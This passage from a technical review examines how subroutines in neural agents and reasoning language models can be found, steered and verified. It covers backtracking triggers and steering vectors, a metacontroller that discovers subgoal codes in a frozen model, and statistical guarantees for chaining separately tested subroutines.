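Both models contain the signal, but it causes backtracking in only one of them. The signal is therefore a trigger, and the mechanism that carries out the backtracking must depend on something that the reasoning training changed. In the options framework, a trigger influences the choice to start an option, while the mechanism is closer to the option's policy. The stimulation experiments in mice suggested a similar division of control.

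Controlling a trigger lets an auditor change how often a routine runs, but it reveals little about what the routine does, such as whether the model returns to the step containing the mistake or merely repeats its answer. The same opening word can also lead to different behaviour, so what looks like one subroutine may be several. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) examined the same 8-billion-parameter distilled model and found a small set of features that make "wait" more or less likely. Some were associated with restarting from the beginning, and others with recalling a fact, expressing uncertainty or double-checking.

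Whether training adds the mechanism or only the trigger seems to depend on the kind of training. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, a study whose revised version appeared in 2026, compared nine reasoning models with their base models. For each pair they built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model tells it when to change course:

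1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes it.
2. If they disagree, a classifier reads the reasoning model's activations and picks one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step.
3. The hybrid adds a steering vector for that kind of step to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token.

The score is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored 61.1 per cent, its reasoning version 95.8 and the hybrid 81.8. The hybrid closed 20.7 of the 34.7 points, or about 60 per cent. These are the averages over three sets of problems:

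| Reasoning model | Training | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 95% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 81% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 62% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 68% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Imitation | −2% |
| R1-Distill 8B | Imitation | −3% |
| R1-Distill 14B | Imitation | 19% |
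| R1-Distill 32B | Imitation | 20% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 20% |

The average for the models trained only by reinforcement learning is 76 per cent. The paper gives 11 per cent for imitation, but that figure is reached only by including QwQ-32B, and the four distilled models average about 8.5. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use routines it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones. The 32-billion-parameter comparison is the fairest because all three reasoning models of that size started from the same base model.

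The hybrid closed none of the gap for the 8-billion-parameter distilled model, which is the one Ward and colleagues studied. The two results are compatible because the base model had a signal related to backtracking but apparently lacked the routine. Venhoff and colleagues caution that the low scores could also mean their method failed to find the right vectors.

The high scores are also hard to credit to the base model alone, because the reasoning model runs alongside it at every token and supplies both the timing and the kind of step. In tests on two of the pairs, choosing the kind of step at random reduced the share of the gap closed from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent. A choice among ten kinds of step conveys only about 3.3 bits, and the hybrids for models trained by reinforcement learning steered just 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. That seems too little to pass on whole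 solutions, but the reasoning model may still contribute to them. The score also combines every kind of step, so it doesn't show that any particular base model can backtrack.

A trigger can be as small as one word. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a single vector added at the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, leaving the model itself unchanged. The vector closed more than half of the gap between the original model and a fully trained one. Its main effect was to make the model begin its answer with "To". When the researchers put "To" after each question instead of using the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. The word contains no mathematics, so whatever solved the extra problems was already in the model. The effect was weaker in a Llama model,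 where the opening word was "Step".

### Whether models use the signals that steer them

In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) found a second way to control backtracking. They studied three 32-billion-parameter models: Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, whose training included reinforcement learning, and a distilled R1 model. All three often reconsidered an answer without changing it. In 84 to 89 per cent of their attempts, they proposed only one distinct answer, but repeated it so that it appeared five to nine times on average.

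The researchers interrupted the models after each proposed answer and asked how confident they were on a scale from 0 to 9. They computed a steering vector from the difference in activations between high and low confidence and tested it at 500 proposed answers. Adding the vector made the next word 22 to 34 percentage points less likely to begin backtracking, and subtracting it made this 36 to 42 points more likely. When they kept adding it after an early proposal, the models went on to propose about four fewer answers and wrote 1,323 fewer tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy.

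They also built a vector directly from the difference between final answers and earlier ones. It controlled backtracking about as well but had little effect on stated confidence, and the two vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03. Two almost unrelated directions can therefore control the same behaviour, so finding one that works doesn't show that it is the only trigger, or the usual one.

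Failed steering is also hard to interpret. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering is more reliable when the examples used to build the vector differ from one another in a consistent direction. When that direction varies, the routine may well exist but not be steerable with a single vector.

Even when steering works, it puts the network into unusual states. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that steered activations almost never exactly match those that any prompt would produce. A model's behavior under steering may therefore differ from how it normally works. The theorem does not establish that the mismatch always matters, since a new state can still be very close to an ordinary one.

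Cheng and colleagues measured the confidence direction without changing it, to look for evidence that models normally use it. In Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, its strength correlated with whether the model went on to settle on its answer (0.49 and 0.64). The correlation was zero in the distilled model, even though steering had worked there too. The direction tracked the probability of a backtracking word in all three models, so the distilled model may use it for the next word but not to decide when to stop. Models can also stop for reasons other than confidence, as some settled on an answer after writing, in effect, that they had already spent too long on the problem.

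## Training a second network to find and trigger subroutines

The researchers who steered Sokoban agents and language models chose in advance what to look for, such as the direction of a box or a passage of backtracking, but an auditor may not know what to look for. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (December 2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google used a second network to search instead. It changes the activations of an already trained model, and learns without labels which changes to make and when to switch between them.

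### A model that predicts other agents' moves

The finished model, or base model, learned by imitation from recordings of expert agents visiting coloured cells in a set order. It never received a reward. It had to predict the expert's next action and the next observation from everything observed so far. The recordings did not include the list of cells to visit.

Kobayashi and colleagues used two environments. One is a grid world with walls. In the other, the model has to control the eight joints of a simulated four-legged robot as it walks across a similar grid. The walls and coloured cells are in different places in each episode, and stepping on the wrong colour ends the episode.

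| | Grid world | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 7 × 7, eight colours | 4 × 4, four colours |
| Subgoals | Four fixed pairs of colours | Four single colours |
| Training tasks | 16, with three subgoals each | 16, with three subgoals each |
| Test task | One, with six subgoals | One, with four subgoals |
| Time limit | 100 steps | 500 steps |

The test tasks are longer than the training tasks and visit the subgoals in new orders. With four subgoals, there are twelve possible transitions from one subgoal to another. The training tasks contain eight of these, and the test tasks use only the other four. A model that could only replay familiar sequences would go wrong right after reaching the first subgoal.

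### One controller for each subgoal

Before building the second network, Kobayashi and colleagues used labels to check whether the base model represented subgoals. In the grid world, linear probes identified the current subgoal about 30 per cent of the time in the early layers and about 50 per cent from the middle of the network onwards, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. No observer could always be right, because the first moves towards one cell are often also the first moves towards another. The probes' confidence rose as the expert got further along its route.

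The researchers then trained one controller for each subgoal. A controller is a matrix U that changes the activations e at one layer:

e ← e + Ue

This controller's effect depends on the activations already there, unlike a steering vector, which adds the same amount in every state. With a single activation, U = 0.5 would turn 2 into 3 and −2 into −3, while a steering vector of 1 would turn them into 3 and −1. The base model stayed fixed while each controller learned to make the model's predictions match recordings of experts pursuing that controller's subgoal.

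To test the controllers, the researchers let the base model act in the test tasks and used the true subgoal labels to switch them on in the right order. The agent solved the tasks with a high success rate. This is good evidence under the intervention test, because each controller comes with a specific prediction that the agent will go to a particular subgoal, and the prediction held after transitions that never occurred in training. In the grid world, each controller has only 8,192 adjustable numbers, while the layer sizes of the base model imply about 3 million, so most of the knowledge of how to get around walls must come from the base model.

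Controllers worked best in the middle of the network, although probes could still decode the subgoal from later layers. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the later layers turn a subgoal into individual moves. An auditor who intervened only at the layer with the most accurate probe could wrongly conclude that the model barely uses its subgoal.

### The metacontroller

The second network, which they call the metacontroller, has to produce such controllers without being told the subgoals. It learns from recordings while the base model stays frozen:

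1. The base model processes a whole recording, and part of the metacontroller summarises the activations from its middle layer.
2. At each step t, an encoder uses this summary to propose a code z̃ₜ, a list of eight numbers. It outputs a mean and a variance for each number and draws the proposal at random from that distribution.
3. A switching unit, which sees only the present and the past, outputs a number βₜ between 0 and 1.
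4. The metacontroller mixes the proposal with the previous code.
5. A decoder turns the resulting code into a controller U, which changes the base model's activations as before.

The mixing rule in step 4 is

zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

Suppose one number in the old code is 2 and the proposed new value is −1. The number stays at 2 if β = 0, becomes 1.7 if β = 0.1, and becomes −1 if β = 1.

The encoder reads future steps of the recording because an agent's goal often becomes clear only later. When an agent sets out towards a red cell that lies beyond a green one, only the later steps show which cell was its goal. The switching unit has to work without future steps so that it can also run in a live agent, where those steps haven't happened yet.

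Training minimises the following loss, summed over all the steps of all recordings:

−ln p(aₜ | o₁…oₜ, z₁…zₜ) + α × KL( N(μₜ, Σₜ) ‖ N(0, I) )

The first term is small when the controlled base model gives the expert's action aₜ a high probability. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution, with mean μ and variance Σ, is from pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1. It penalizes the encoder for passing on information about the future, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For one number in the code, this distance is 0 for pure noise and about 3.8 nats for a precise message with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1.

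### Why the switch is nearly all or nothing

In the trained metacontroller, β stays near 0 for most of an episode and jumps to nearly 1 when the expert moves on to a new subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues stress that, unlike methods with a deliberation cost, theirs does not penalise switching directly. They attribute the pattern largely to the information penalty, and the two formulas show how that penalty could produce it.

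When β is 0, the proposal has no effect, so the encoder can propose pure noise, which carries no information. Keeping a code therefore requires no information, but replacing it with a useful one does. If naming a subgoal takes 3 nats and the expert pursues it for 20 steps, naming it at every step takes 60 nats, compared with 3 for naming it once.

Values of β between 0 and 1 are a poor compromise. With β = 0.1 and uninformative proposals, which incur no penalty, only 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, of the original code is left after ten steps, and the rest is noise. To preserve the code, the encoder would have to keep making informative proposals, which are penalised. Replacing the code in one step and then leaving it alone incurs a smaller penalty.

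The timing has a similar explanation. While the expert is still pursuing a subgoal, the old code predicts its moves well and a new one would add little. When the expert turns to another subgoal, the old code starts predicting the wrong moves, so new information improves prediction enough to justify a new code.

The same reasoning explains which units the metacontroller finds in the grid world. The training tasks always combine the eight colours in the same four pairs, so one code can cover a pair, and a second switch between the two colours would add a further penalty. The metacontroller therefore finds four subroutines, one for each pair, whereas a person watching the agent would probably name eight, one for each colour.

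Kobayashi and colleagues call the segmentation "essentially perfect". They show three example recordings from each environment, in which the switches coincide with the true changes. But they give no boundary score like the F1 scores reported for LOVE, so readers can't tell how often the method works this well.

### Frozen and jointly trained base models

The encoder could use fewer bits by sending a single code at the start that describes the whole recording, instead of one code per subgoal. If the 16 training tasks are equally common, naming one of them takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Naming three subgoals separately takes 3 × log₂ 4 = 6 bits, because the loss counts the bits for each code as if it were independent of the previous ones. LOVE's objective has the same weakness. The metacontroller's loss allows the single code as long as the networks can turn it into a correct sequence of three subgoals.

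Kobayashi and colleagues compared training only the metacontroller, with the base model frozen, to training both networks together, which let the base model adapt to the codes it received. With joint training, for most values of α, the metacontroller switched once at the very beginning and kept the same code for the rest of the recording. With a frozen base model, a range of α values produced switches that matched the subgoals.

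When the base model is frozen, the curve of prediction error against information used, plotted for different values of α, has a gap. Predictions are poor just below a certain amount of information, and a small increase improves them sharply. The solutions on the low-error side of the gap are those whose switches match the subgoals. The jointly trained networks show no such jump associated with subgoals.

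A gap like this makes the result less sensitive to α. Suppose three solutions are available:

| Solution | Information used | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Too little information | 4 | 10 |
| One code per subgoal | 6 | 2 |
| Extra detail about each move | 12 | 1.5 |

The loss is the error plus α times the information. One code per subgoal has a lower loss than the first solution when α is below 4, and a lower loss than the third when α is above about 0.08. Without the large drop in error between the first two rows, this range of α would be much narrower. These numbers are invented, but the paper's slope argument works the same way.

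This comparison is the paper's most direct evidence on identification. Both arrangements were trained on recordings with the same subgoals and minimised the same loss, but they divided the recordings differently. The recordings and the loss did not determine the units, which is an example of the underspecification problem. The frozen base model supplied the missing constraint, presumably because it already responded to codes for one subgoal at a time and could not learn to carry out three subgoals from a single code.

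The robot experiment is better evidence than the grid world that freezing the base model matters. For the robot, joint training started from the trained base model, so the two arrangements differed only in freezing, and the match with subgoals still disappeared under joint training. In the grid world, the jointly trained networks started from random weights, so they lacked both the freezing and the base model's earlier training.

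The result also comes from a narrow sample. Kobayashi and colleagues chose one base model at random for each curve, because the curves differed between models and averaging them would have hidden the gap. They trained ten metacontrollers for each value of α and judged by hand whether the switches matched the subgoals. Repeating the experiment with several base models and an automatic boundary score would be straightforward.

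### Reinforcement learning over the codes

The codes also give the agent a new set of actions to learn with. In the procedure that Kobayashi and colleagues call internal reinforcement learning, a new high-level policy replaces the encoder and picks a code based on the base model's activations up to the present. The decoder turns the code into a controller, and the base model acts under that controller until β crosses a threshold and the policy picks again. The policy learns while the base model, the decoder and the switching unit stay fixed.

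The agent earns a reward of 1 for completing the whole test task and 0 otherwise. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which samples one primitive action at a time from the base model, succeeds by chance roughly once in a million episodes. The learning algorithm compares each episode's reward with the average of its batch, so the agent learns nothing from a batch with no successes.

Choosing among subgoals makes the search much smaller. If every code led reliably to one of four subgoals, random choices would get six in a row right about once in 4,096 attempts. The actual codes are not that reliable, but the full method still started with the highest success rate of the methods tested.

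| Method | Difference from the full method | Outcome within a million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reinforcement learning | None | High success rate |
| A new code at every step | β fixed at 1, in discovery as well | Good start, but fails to learn |
| Joint training | Base model not frozen during discovery | Stays close to zero |
| CompILE | An earlier method finds the codes | Stays close to zero |
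| Ordinary reinforcement learning | No codes, one action at a time | Fails to learn |

The researchers ran each method 30 times and compared medians. For most methods, these runs used three metacontrollers for each of ten base models. In the robot task, they divided the success rate by the expert's, which was only 70 per cent on the test task.

The agent that received a new code at every step often succeeded early in training, so changing the activations at random was enough to explore well. But the agent could not build on its successes. In this comparison, the long duration of the codes therefore mattered mainly for credit assignment, whereas Nachum and colleagues had traced most of the benefit of hierarchy to exploration.

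To explain this, Kobayashi and colleagues compare two learning updates for the high-level policy. With return r, the policy changes in proportion to one of these sums:

- r × the sum, over every step, of ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ, zₜ)
- r × the sum, over every switch, of ∇ log π(z | s)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The first update gives credit to each primitive action, and the second only to the choice of codes. In the grid world, the first sum can have 100 terms, while the second needs six in a perfect run. Each random action adds noise to the first sum even if it didn't affect success, so the sum's variance grows with the length of the episode. The second update avoids this but gets noisier as the code gets longer, so a compact code is important. The calculation assumes a single code per episode, so it supports the explanation but doesn't predict the size of the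 effect.

CompILE, the earlier hierarchical method in the table, also learns codes and boundaries from unlabelled recordings. Unlike the metacontroller, it requires the researchers to specify in advance how often they expect a switch and the maximum number of segments, which they set to four. They adapted it to control the same kind of base model, but gave it the raw observations instead of the activations. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain its failure, since they tried 72 combinations of discovery settings for CompILE and seven for their own method, but the adaptation may have put it at a disadvantage.

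For every method, the researchers picked the discovery settings that gave the best median score in reinforcement learning, so the comparison between methods is fair in this respect. However, the metacontroller's success on the test tasks was not entirely unsupervised, because reward on those tasks helped to choose α, even though nobody labelled the subgoals. An auditor with a finished agent and no such task would have to choose α another way, perhaps by looking for the gap in the curve.

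### Whether the subroutines were already in the base model

Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that models trained only to predict the next action also develop representations of longer actions. The small controllers and the frozen-model comparison support this conclusion, as does a test that varied the base model's training. The subgoal controllers generally did better on new orders when the base model had been trained for longer. The controllers had the same form throughout, so the improvement must come from the base model.

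A direct test of the unsupervised codes gave weaker results. For the robot, the researchers ran the metacontroller on random codes and noted which code was active when the robot visited a particular colour. They then inserted that code in other episodes to test whether it would send the robot to the same colour.

| Test | Success without the code | Success with the code |
|---|---|---|
| New layout, code inserted at step 30 | 23% | 36% |
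| A transition missing from the training tasks | 10% | 24% |

Both changes are in the predicted direction, and in some episodes the robot turned round to reach the colour, which the experts rarely did. But the code for "go to blue" fails 64 per cent of the time, so it is not yet a dependable subroutine. This is partly because of how the researchers collected the codes. A robot walking under a random code may reach blue by accident, and the code is then wrongly labelled "go to blue". Codes selected by reinforcement learning presumably work better, since the trained agents complete whole sequences, but Kobayashi and colleagues did not test those codes individually.

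The tasks also make the subroutines unusually easy to find. In every recording, the expert pursues one subgoal at a time from a set of four, with sharp boundaries between them. A good predictor has to infer the current subgoal. The experiments don't show what the metacontroller would find in behaviour where goals overlap or change gradually. It might produce clean boundaries there too, because the mixing rule and the penalty on information favour long stretches with abrupt changes regardless of the data.

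The second network supplies some of the structure. In the options framework, the base model provides most of the option's policy, while the metacontroller provides the termination condition and the memory of which option is running. Every code can start in any state. This resembles Dec-Options, where the loop that kept a sub-policy running was not part of the original network. The base model has some persistence without the metacontroller, because it can infer from its recent moves where it was heading. On its own, however, it reproduced sequences from its training data and did not try new combinations of subgoals. The only evidence that its subgoals can be recombined comes from runs in which something else chose them.

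Random errors in the expert's moves did not prevent the base model from forming its representations, but the metacontroller needed cleaner recordings to compress behaviour into codes. The researchers used error-free experts for the grid world and, for the robot, the expert's average action at each step instead of a randomly sampled one. An audit that failed to find codes in an agent trained on messy human behaviour would therefore be weak evidence that the agent has no subroutines.

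One missing control would help separate the contributions of the two networks. An experimenter could train base models of the same design on different kinds of behaviour, freeze them and fit identical metacontrollers. If the same units appeared every time, they would probably come from the metacontroller or its training data. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) reports a similar control on a different problem, using transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly to follow links in a graph. Pairs of models started with identical weights and received identical inputs, but learned from different target answers. The experimenters then froze the models and used small added maps to try to make each one stay put, follow one link or follow two. How well this worked depended on what the frozen model had learned, so the added maps could not supply every step by themselves. The same may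 be true of the metacontroller, but this result does not establish it, because the metacontroller is larger and has a memory.

### Replications and larger models

The only replication to surface by early December 2026 is informal. The PyPI page for *metacontroller-pytorch*, an open-source version of the method, credits a contributor with reproducing interpretable segmentation in BabyAI, another grid world, but gives no boundary scores or reinforcement learning results. It lists several corrected errors, including a switching unit that did not receive the previous code. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, dates the project to 27 December 2025, within days of the paper. No detailed published criticism of the paper has surfaced, nor has any test of the metacontroller on a large language model.

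Kobayashi and colleagues suggest applying metacontrollers to language-model reasoning next. They argue that metacontrollers may suit it better than sparse autoencoders, a common tool that describes activations using a few active features from a large set. A sparse autoencoder treats each token separately, while a metacontroller keeps a code until there is reason to change it. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) gives some support to the claim about sparse autoencoders. In the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS-20B, the most active feature of a sparse autoencoder changed frequently from one token to the next and did not follow the phases of the model's reasoning. Whether a metacontroller would follow them is untested.

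Related methods for language models share only parts of the design. *OLLM* (2026) adds a small set of learned codes to a frozen language model and trains about 1.6 per cent as many parameters as a full model would need. It selects a code for every token, so its "options" need not last longer than one token. *INTACT* (2026) also keeps the language model frozen and trains an encoder to replace written reasoning steps with blocks of vectors. Those steps come from reference solutions, so the method does not have to discover them. The controller in *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* reads a language model's activations and learns when to change which specialised parts are available. The language model learns at the same time, and in the robot experiment this kind of joint training destroyed the match with subgoals. Long-lasting choices in such a system are therefore poor evidence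 that the units existed before joint training.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026), the agent writes each subgoal in words instead of a hidden code, then makes several tool calls under it. An auditor can read the subgoal without decoding it, but still has to check that the tool calls work toward it.

Parts of the result may carry over to larger models. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a close parallel to the supervised controllers, in models that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Simple linear readings and adjustments of these models' activations were enough to steer chosen features of the movement, both in simulation and on a real robot. This shows that linear control works at a larger scale, although an adjustment to a feature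 such as speed is not a subroutine.

Evidence about longer plans is more limited. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested probes on GPT-OSS-20B in a grid world. After the model had reasoned, the best probe predicted its next move 66 per cent of the time. The best accuracy for five moves in a row was 7.3 per cent, against 0.1 per cent for guessing. Larger probes did not do consistently better, which suggests that the probes were reading information from the model rather than solving the maze themselves. But the probes were tested only on exact moves, and a model could represent "go to the door" without having chosen every step.

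Large robot models seem to struggle most with recombining subroutines. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) altered several parts of a familiar instruction at once, and in 21 of 30 runs the robot carried out another task from its training data instead. The instruction seems to have selected a whole demonstrated task, as if that task were a single whole-trajectory skill. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports a problem in moving between subtasks. In a sorting task, the model OpenVLA-OFT almost stopped moving after placing the first cube and never went on to the next, while another model, π0.5, continued.

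The closest parallel to inserting a code partway through an episode comes from *Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026). It tested π0.5 and an earlier model, π0, by changing the instruction to a different object after 20 or 40 steps:

| Response to the new instruction | π0.5, step 20 | π0.5, step 40 | π0, step 20 | π0, step 40 |
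|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model continues from where it is | 25.0% | 14.6% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Arm retreats and starts again | 97.9% | 89.6% | 89.6% | 70.8% |
| Added method moves the arm to a familiar approach | 70.8% | 91.7% | 64.6% | 79.2% |

The models could usually handle the new object once the arm was in a familiar position, so they had the behaviour but lacked a way to start it from the middle of another task. In effect, the behaviour has a hidden initiation set that can't be identified from the written instruction. The same problem may explain some of the failures when Kobayashi and colleagues inserted a code partway through an episode, but their test doesn't distinguish bad codes from good ones started in unfamiliar states.

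## Testing subroutines one at a time against a specification

Some of the robot models in the previous section could handle a new object, but only after the arm had moved to a familiar position. The behaviour worked within a starting region that nobody had written down, and an auditor needs a specification that states that region.

*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) proposed specifications of this kind and showed how testing subroutines separately can support a guarantee for a whole task. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extended the framework to agents that observe only part of their surroundings and included the full proof. The designers choose the subroutines before training, so the framework is a way to test subroutines, not to identify them.

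### A contract for each subroutine

A subroutine's specification defines the entry states where it may start and the exit states where it must end, and sets a time limit T and a required success probability p. The subroutine meets its specification if, from every entry state, its policy reaches an exit state within T steps with probability at least p.

This requirement is strict because it applies to every entry state. Suppose a subroutine has 100 entry states, always succeeds from 99 of them and succeeds half the time from the last. Its average success rate across those states is 99.5 per cent, but it fails a specification with p = 0.98.

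For any two subroutines A and B, it must also be true that either all of A's exit states are entry states of B or none are. If A could end in any of four cells near a door but B could start from only three of them, the plan "A, then B" would sometimes fail. The designers would have to widen B's entry conditions or narrow A's exit conditions.

A small high-level model then represents the whole task. Its actions are the subroutines, and each one leads either to the next group of states, with probability p, or to permanent failure. Standard planning algorithms find the sequence of subroutines most likely to reach the goal. The model is pessimistic because it counts a missed exit as the end of the task, even if another subroutine could have recovered.

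### Why the parts guarantee the whole

Neary and colleagues prove that if every subroutine meets its specification, the real agent succeeds at least as often as the high-level model predicts. Take a plan that runs A, B and C. A starts in one of its entry states, so it reaches an exit state with probability at least p_A. Nobody knows how often it ends in each exit state, but all of them are entry states of B, and B succeeds from each with probability at least p_B. An average of numbers that are all at least p_B is also at least p_B, whatever the weights. A and B therefore both succeed with probability at least p_A × p_B, and repeating the step for C gives

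P(success) ≥ p_A × p_B × p_C

If a plan can reach the goal through several different sequences, their probabilities add up, because no single run can follow two of them.

The proof doesn't assume that the subroutines succeed independently. The bound holds even if A tends to end in the states that are hardest for B, because p_B already covers B's worst entry state.

Testing subroutines one at a time assumes that each policy uses only what it has observed since it started. A recurrent network, such as those that play Sokoban, can carry activations from one subroutine into the next, so an auditor would have to treat its memory as part of the entry state. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) list this as an open problem in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, because current methods cannot easily determine which memory states can arise in practice.

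### How many trials a guarantee needs

If three subroutines run in sequence, each with a success rate of 0.98, the guaranteed success rate for the whole sequence is only 0.98³ ≈ 0.941, which misses a target of 0.95. With equal rates, each needs 0.95^(1/3) ≈ 0.983. If one can only reach 0.97, the other two need about 0.990 each, and if one cannot exceed 0.94, the sequence will miss the target however much the others improve. Neary and colleagues use an optimiser to find the least demanding set of rates that still allows some plan to meet the target.

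Suppose an auditor tests one subroutine from one entry state. If its true success rate is below 0.983, it has less than a 5 per cent chance of completing 176 independent trials without a failure. So 176 trials without a failure support a success rate of at least 0.983 at 95 per cent confidence. A test that allows one failure needs about 278 trials for the same confidence.

The number of trials also depends on what the auditor wants to claim:

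| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| One subroutine reaches 0.983 from one entry state | 176 |
| One subroutine reaches 0.983 from each of 25 entry states | 176 from each state, 4,400 in all |
| Three subroutines get separate certificates, and none of the certificates is wrong | 240 for each subroutine |
| A chain of three subroutines reaches 0.95 | 59 for each subroutine |

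The last three rows assume that each trial starts from a known entry state, and the last two use one such state per subroutine.

Certifying the subroutines separately takes more trials because each bad one has its own chance of passing. With 176 trials each, the chance that at least one of three bad subroutines passes can be as high as 14 per cent. If the auditor approves the three only as a set, 176 trials each are enough, because the set passes only if every subroutine does, and any one bad subroutine has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing.

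Testing the whole chain takes only 59 trials of each subroutine because a shortfall in any of them lowers the same overall success rate. If the three success rates multiply to less than 0.95, the chance of seeing no failures is below 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent. But this test provides little information about any one subroutine, which could have a success rate of 0.95 if the other two were perfect. Testing subroutines individually takes more trials for a single task, but the extra trials are worthwhile when the subroutines appear in other tasks.

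### The labyrinth experiments

Neary and colleagues tested the framework in a labyrinth of rooms, some containing lava. The agent had to get from the top left corner to the bottom left with probability at least 0.95, and touching lava ended the attempt. Twelve possible subroutines each crossed part of the labyrinth. In the grid version, one action in ten had the effect of a different one. After each round of training a subroutine, the researchers ran it 300 times from randomly chosen entry states to estimate its success rate.

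The high-level model first selected the shortest route, which used four subroutines and passed through the lava rooms. One of the four needed a success rate of 0.97 but was still at 0.88 when its training budget of 500,000 steps ran out. That capped the whole route's success rate at 0.88, so the model switched to a longer route without lava. The new route met the target using five other subroutines, each of which needed a success rate of about 0.99.

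When the agent saw only images of its immediate surroundings, the subroutine for the same lava room reached a success rate of 0.94. The model predicted a success rate of 0.91 for the whole route and again switched. In the grid version, predictions closely matched the measured success rate throughout training.

Training the subroutines took fewer than two million steps in total, while training a single policy for the whole grid labyrinth took about thirty million. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the designers had told the hierarchical agent where each subroutine should start and end.

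In a further experiment, on reuse, the researchers built four labyrinths from the same six rooms, this time with a ball that the agent had to roll to the goal. The agent trained three subroutines for the first labyrinth in 150,000 steps. In the second, it reused two of them and trained one more, and the measured success rate matched the prediction. By the fourth labyrinth, it already had every subroutine it needed. Before the agent took a step there, the high-level model predicted that the new combination would meet the 0.95 target.

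This is good evidence of recurrence, because the same trained policies worked as parts of different routes. However, the rooms were identical and each policy received its position relative to its own starting point, so its inputs were much the same in every labyrinth. Reusing a test result also carries any error in it into each new prediction. For example, if 300 runs happened to overstate a subroutine's success rate, the predictions would be too high for every labyrinth where it was used.

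### The worst entry state

The theorem requires the success rate from the worst entry state, but runs from randomly chosen entry states estimate the average rate. Suppose one entry state in 100 always leads to failure. In 300 runs, an auditor would expect about three failures and an estimate of 0.99, which is above the required 0.983. But if the preceding subroutine always ended in that state, the chain would never succeed.

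Neary and colleagues concede that their worst-case estimates are rough, especially for the rolling ball, which has infinitely many possible entry states. They say the estimates were still good enough for choosing routes and deciding what to train. The close match between prediction and measurement supports this, but only for the hand-offs that occurred in those runs. In the grid version, a tester who knew the odds of a slip could have calculated the exact success rate from every entry state.

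Another response is to average over the states where the agent actually enters, instead of taking the worst case. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy for each exit of each room, along with a simplified model of the room, and proves a statistical bound on the difference between the success values in the model and in the real room. These values are discounted, so a slow success counts for less than a fast one.

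The bound can be loose because it multiplies the model's average one-step error by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. A one-step error of 0.1 per cent then allows an average gap of nearly 10 percentage points, before any allowance for sampling error. In a grid world with moving obstacles, Delgrange and colleagues observed values close to those they had predicted. But the average applies only to the entry states it came from, so it could be wrong if a new neighbouring room sends the agent in through a different part of the doorway.

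Formal verification can check a whole region of states without sampling. Marzari and colleagues explain that the most mature tools check a single decision, such as whether a policy ever chooses "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead. Some tools also map the inputs that lead to an unsafe choice. On one aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all of these inputs, while an approximate method found 90.5 per cent of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds.

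A subroutine's specification covers many decisions in a row, so checking it also requires a model of how the environment responds. The number of possible paths grows quickly with the number of steps. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmark for multi-step verification, and they add that worst-case methods either miss rare failures over long periods or greatly overstate them.

### When one subroutine ends where the next cannot start

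The composability rule prevents bad hand-offs only if the written entry conditions are true. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) distinguishes a skill's stated entry region from the region where its policy actually succeeds, and requires the stated region to lie inside the actual one. If the stated region is too wide, a planner will call the skill where it fails, and if it is much too narrow, the planner will miss calls that would have worked.

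Such failures are still a problem in robotics. *Motion Planning-Augmented Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Mobile Manipulation* (Kim and Choi, 2026) studies a simulated household robot that drives to an object and then picks it up. The robot may drive successfully but stop where it can't reach the object. Some earlier tests avoided this by teleporting the robot into a good position between subtasks.

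Kim and Choi removed the teleporting. They gave the driving subroutine a target region of positions from which the arm could reach the object, instead of a single target point. They also rewarded the robot for following a planned path during training. Driving succeeded about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a robot with a point target and no path reward. Because the target and the reward both changed, the comparison doesn't show how much the region helped.

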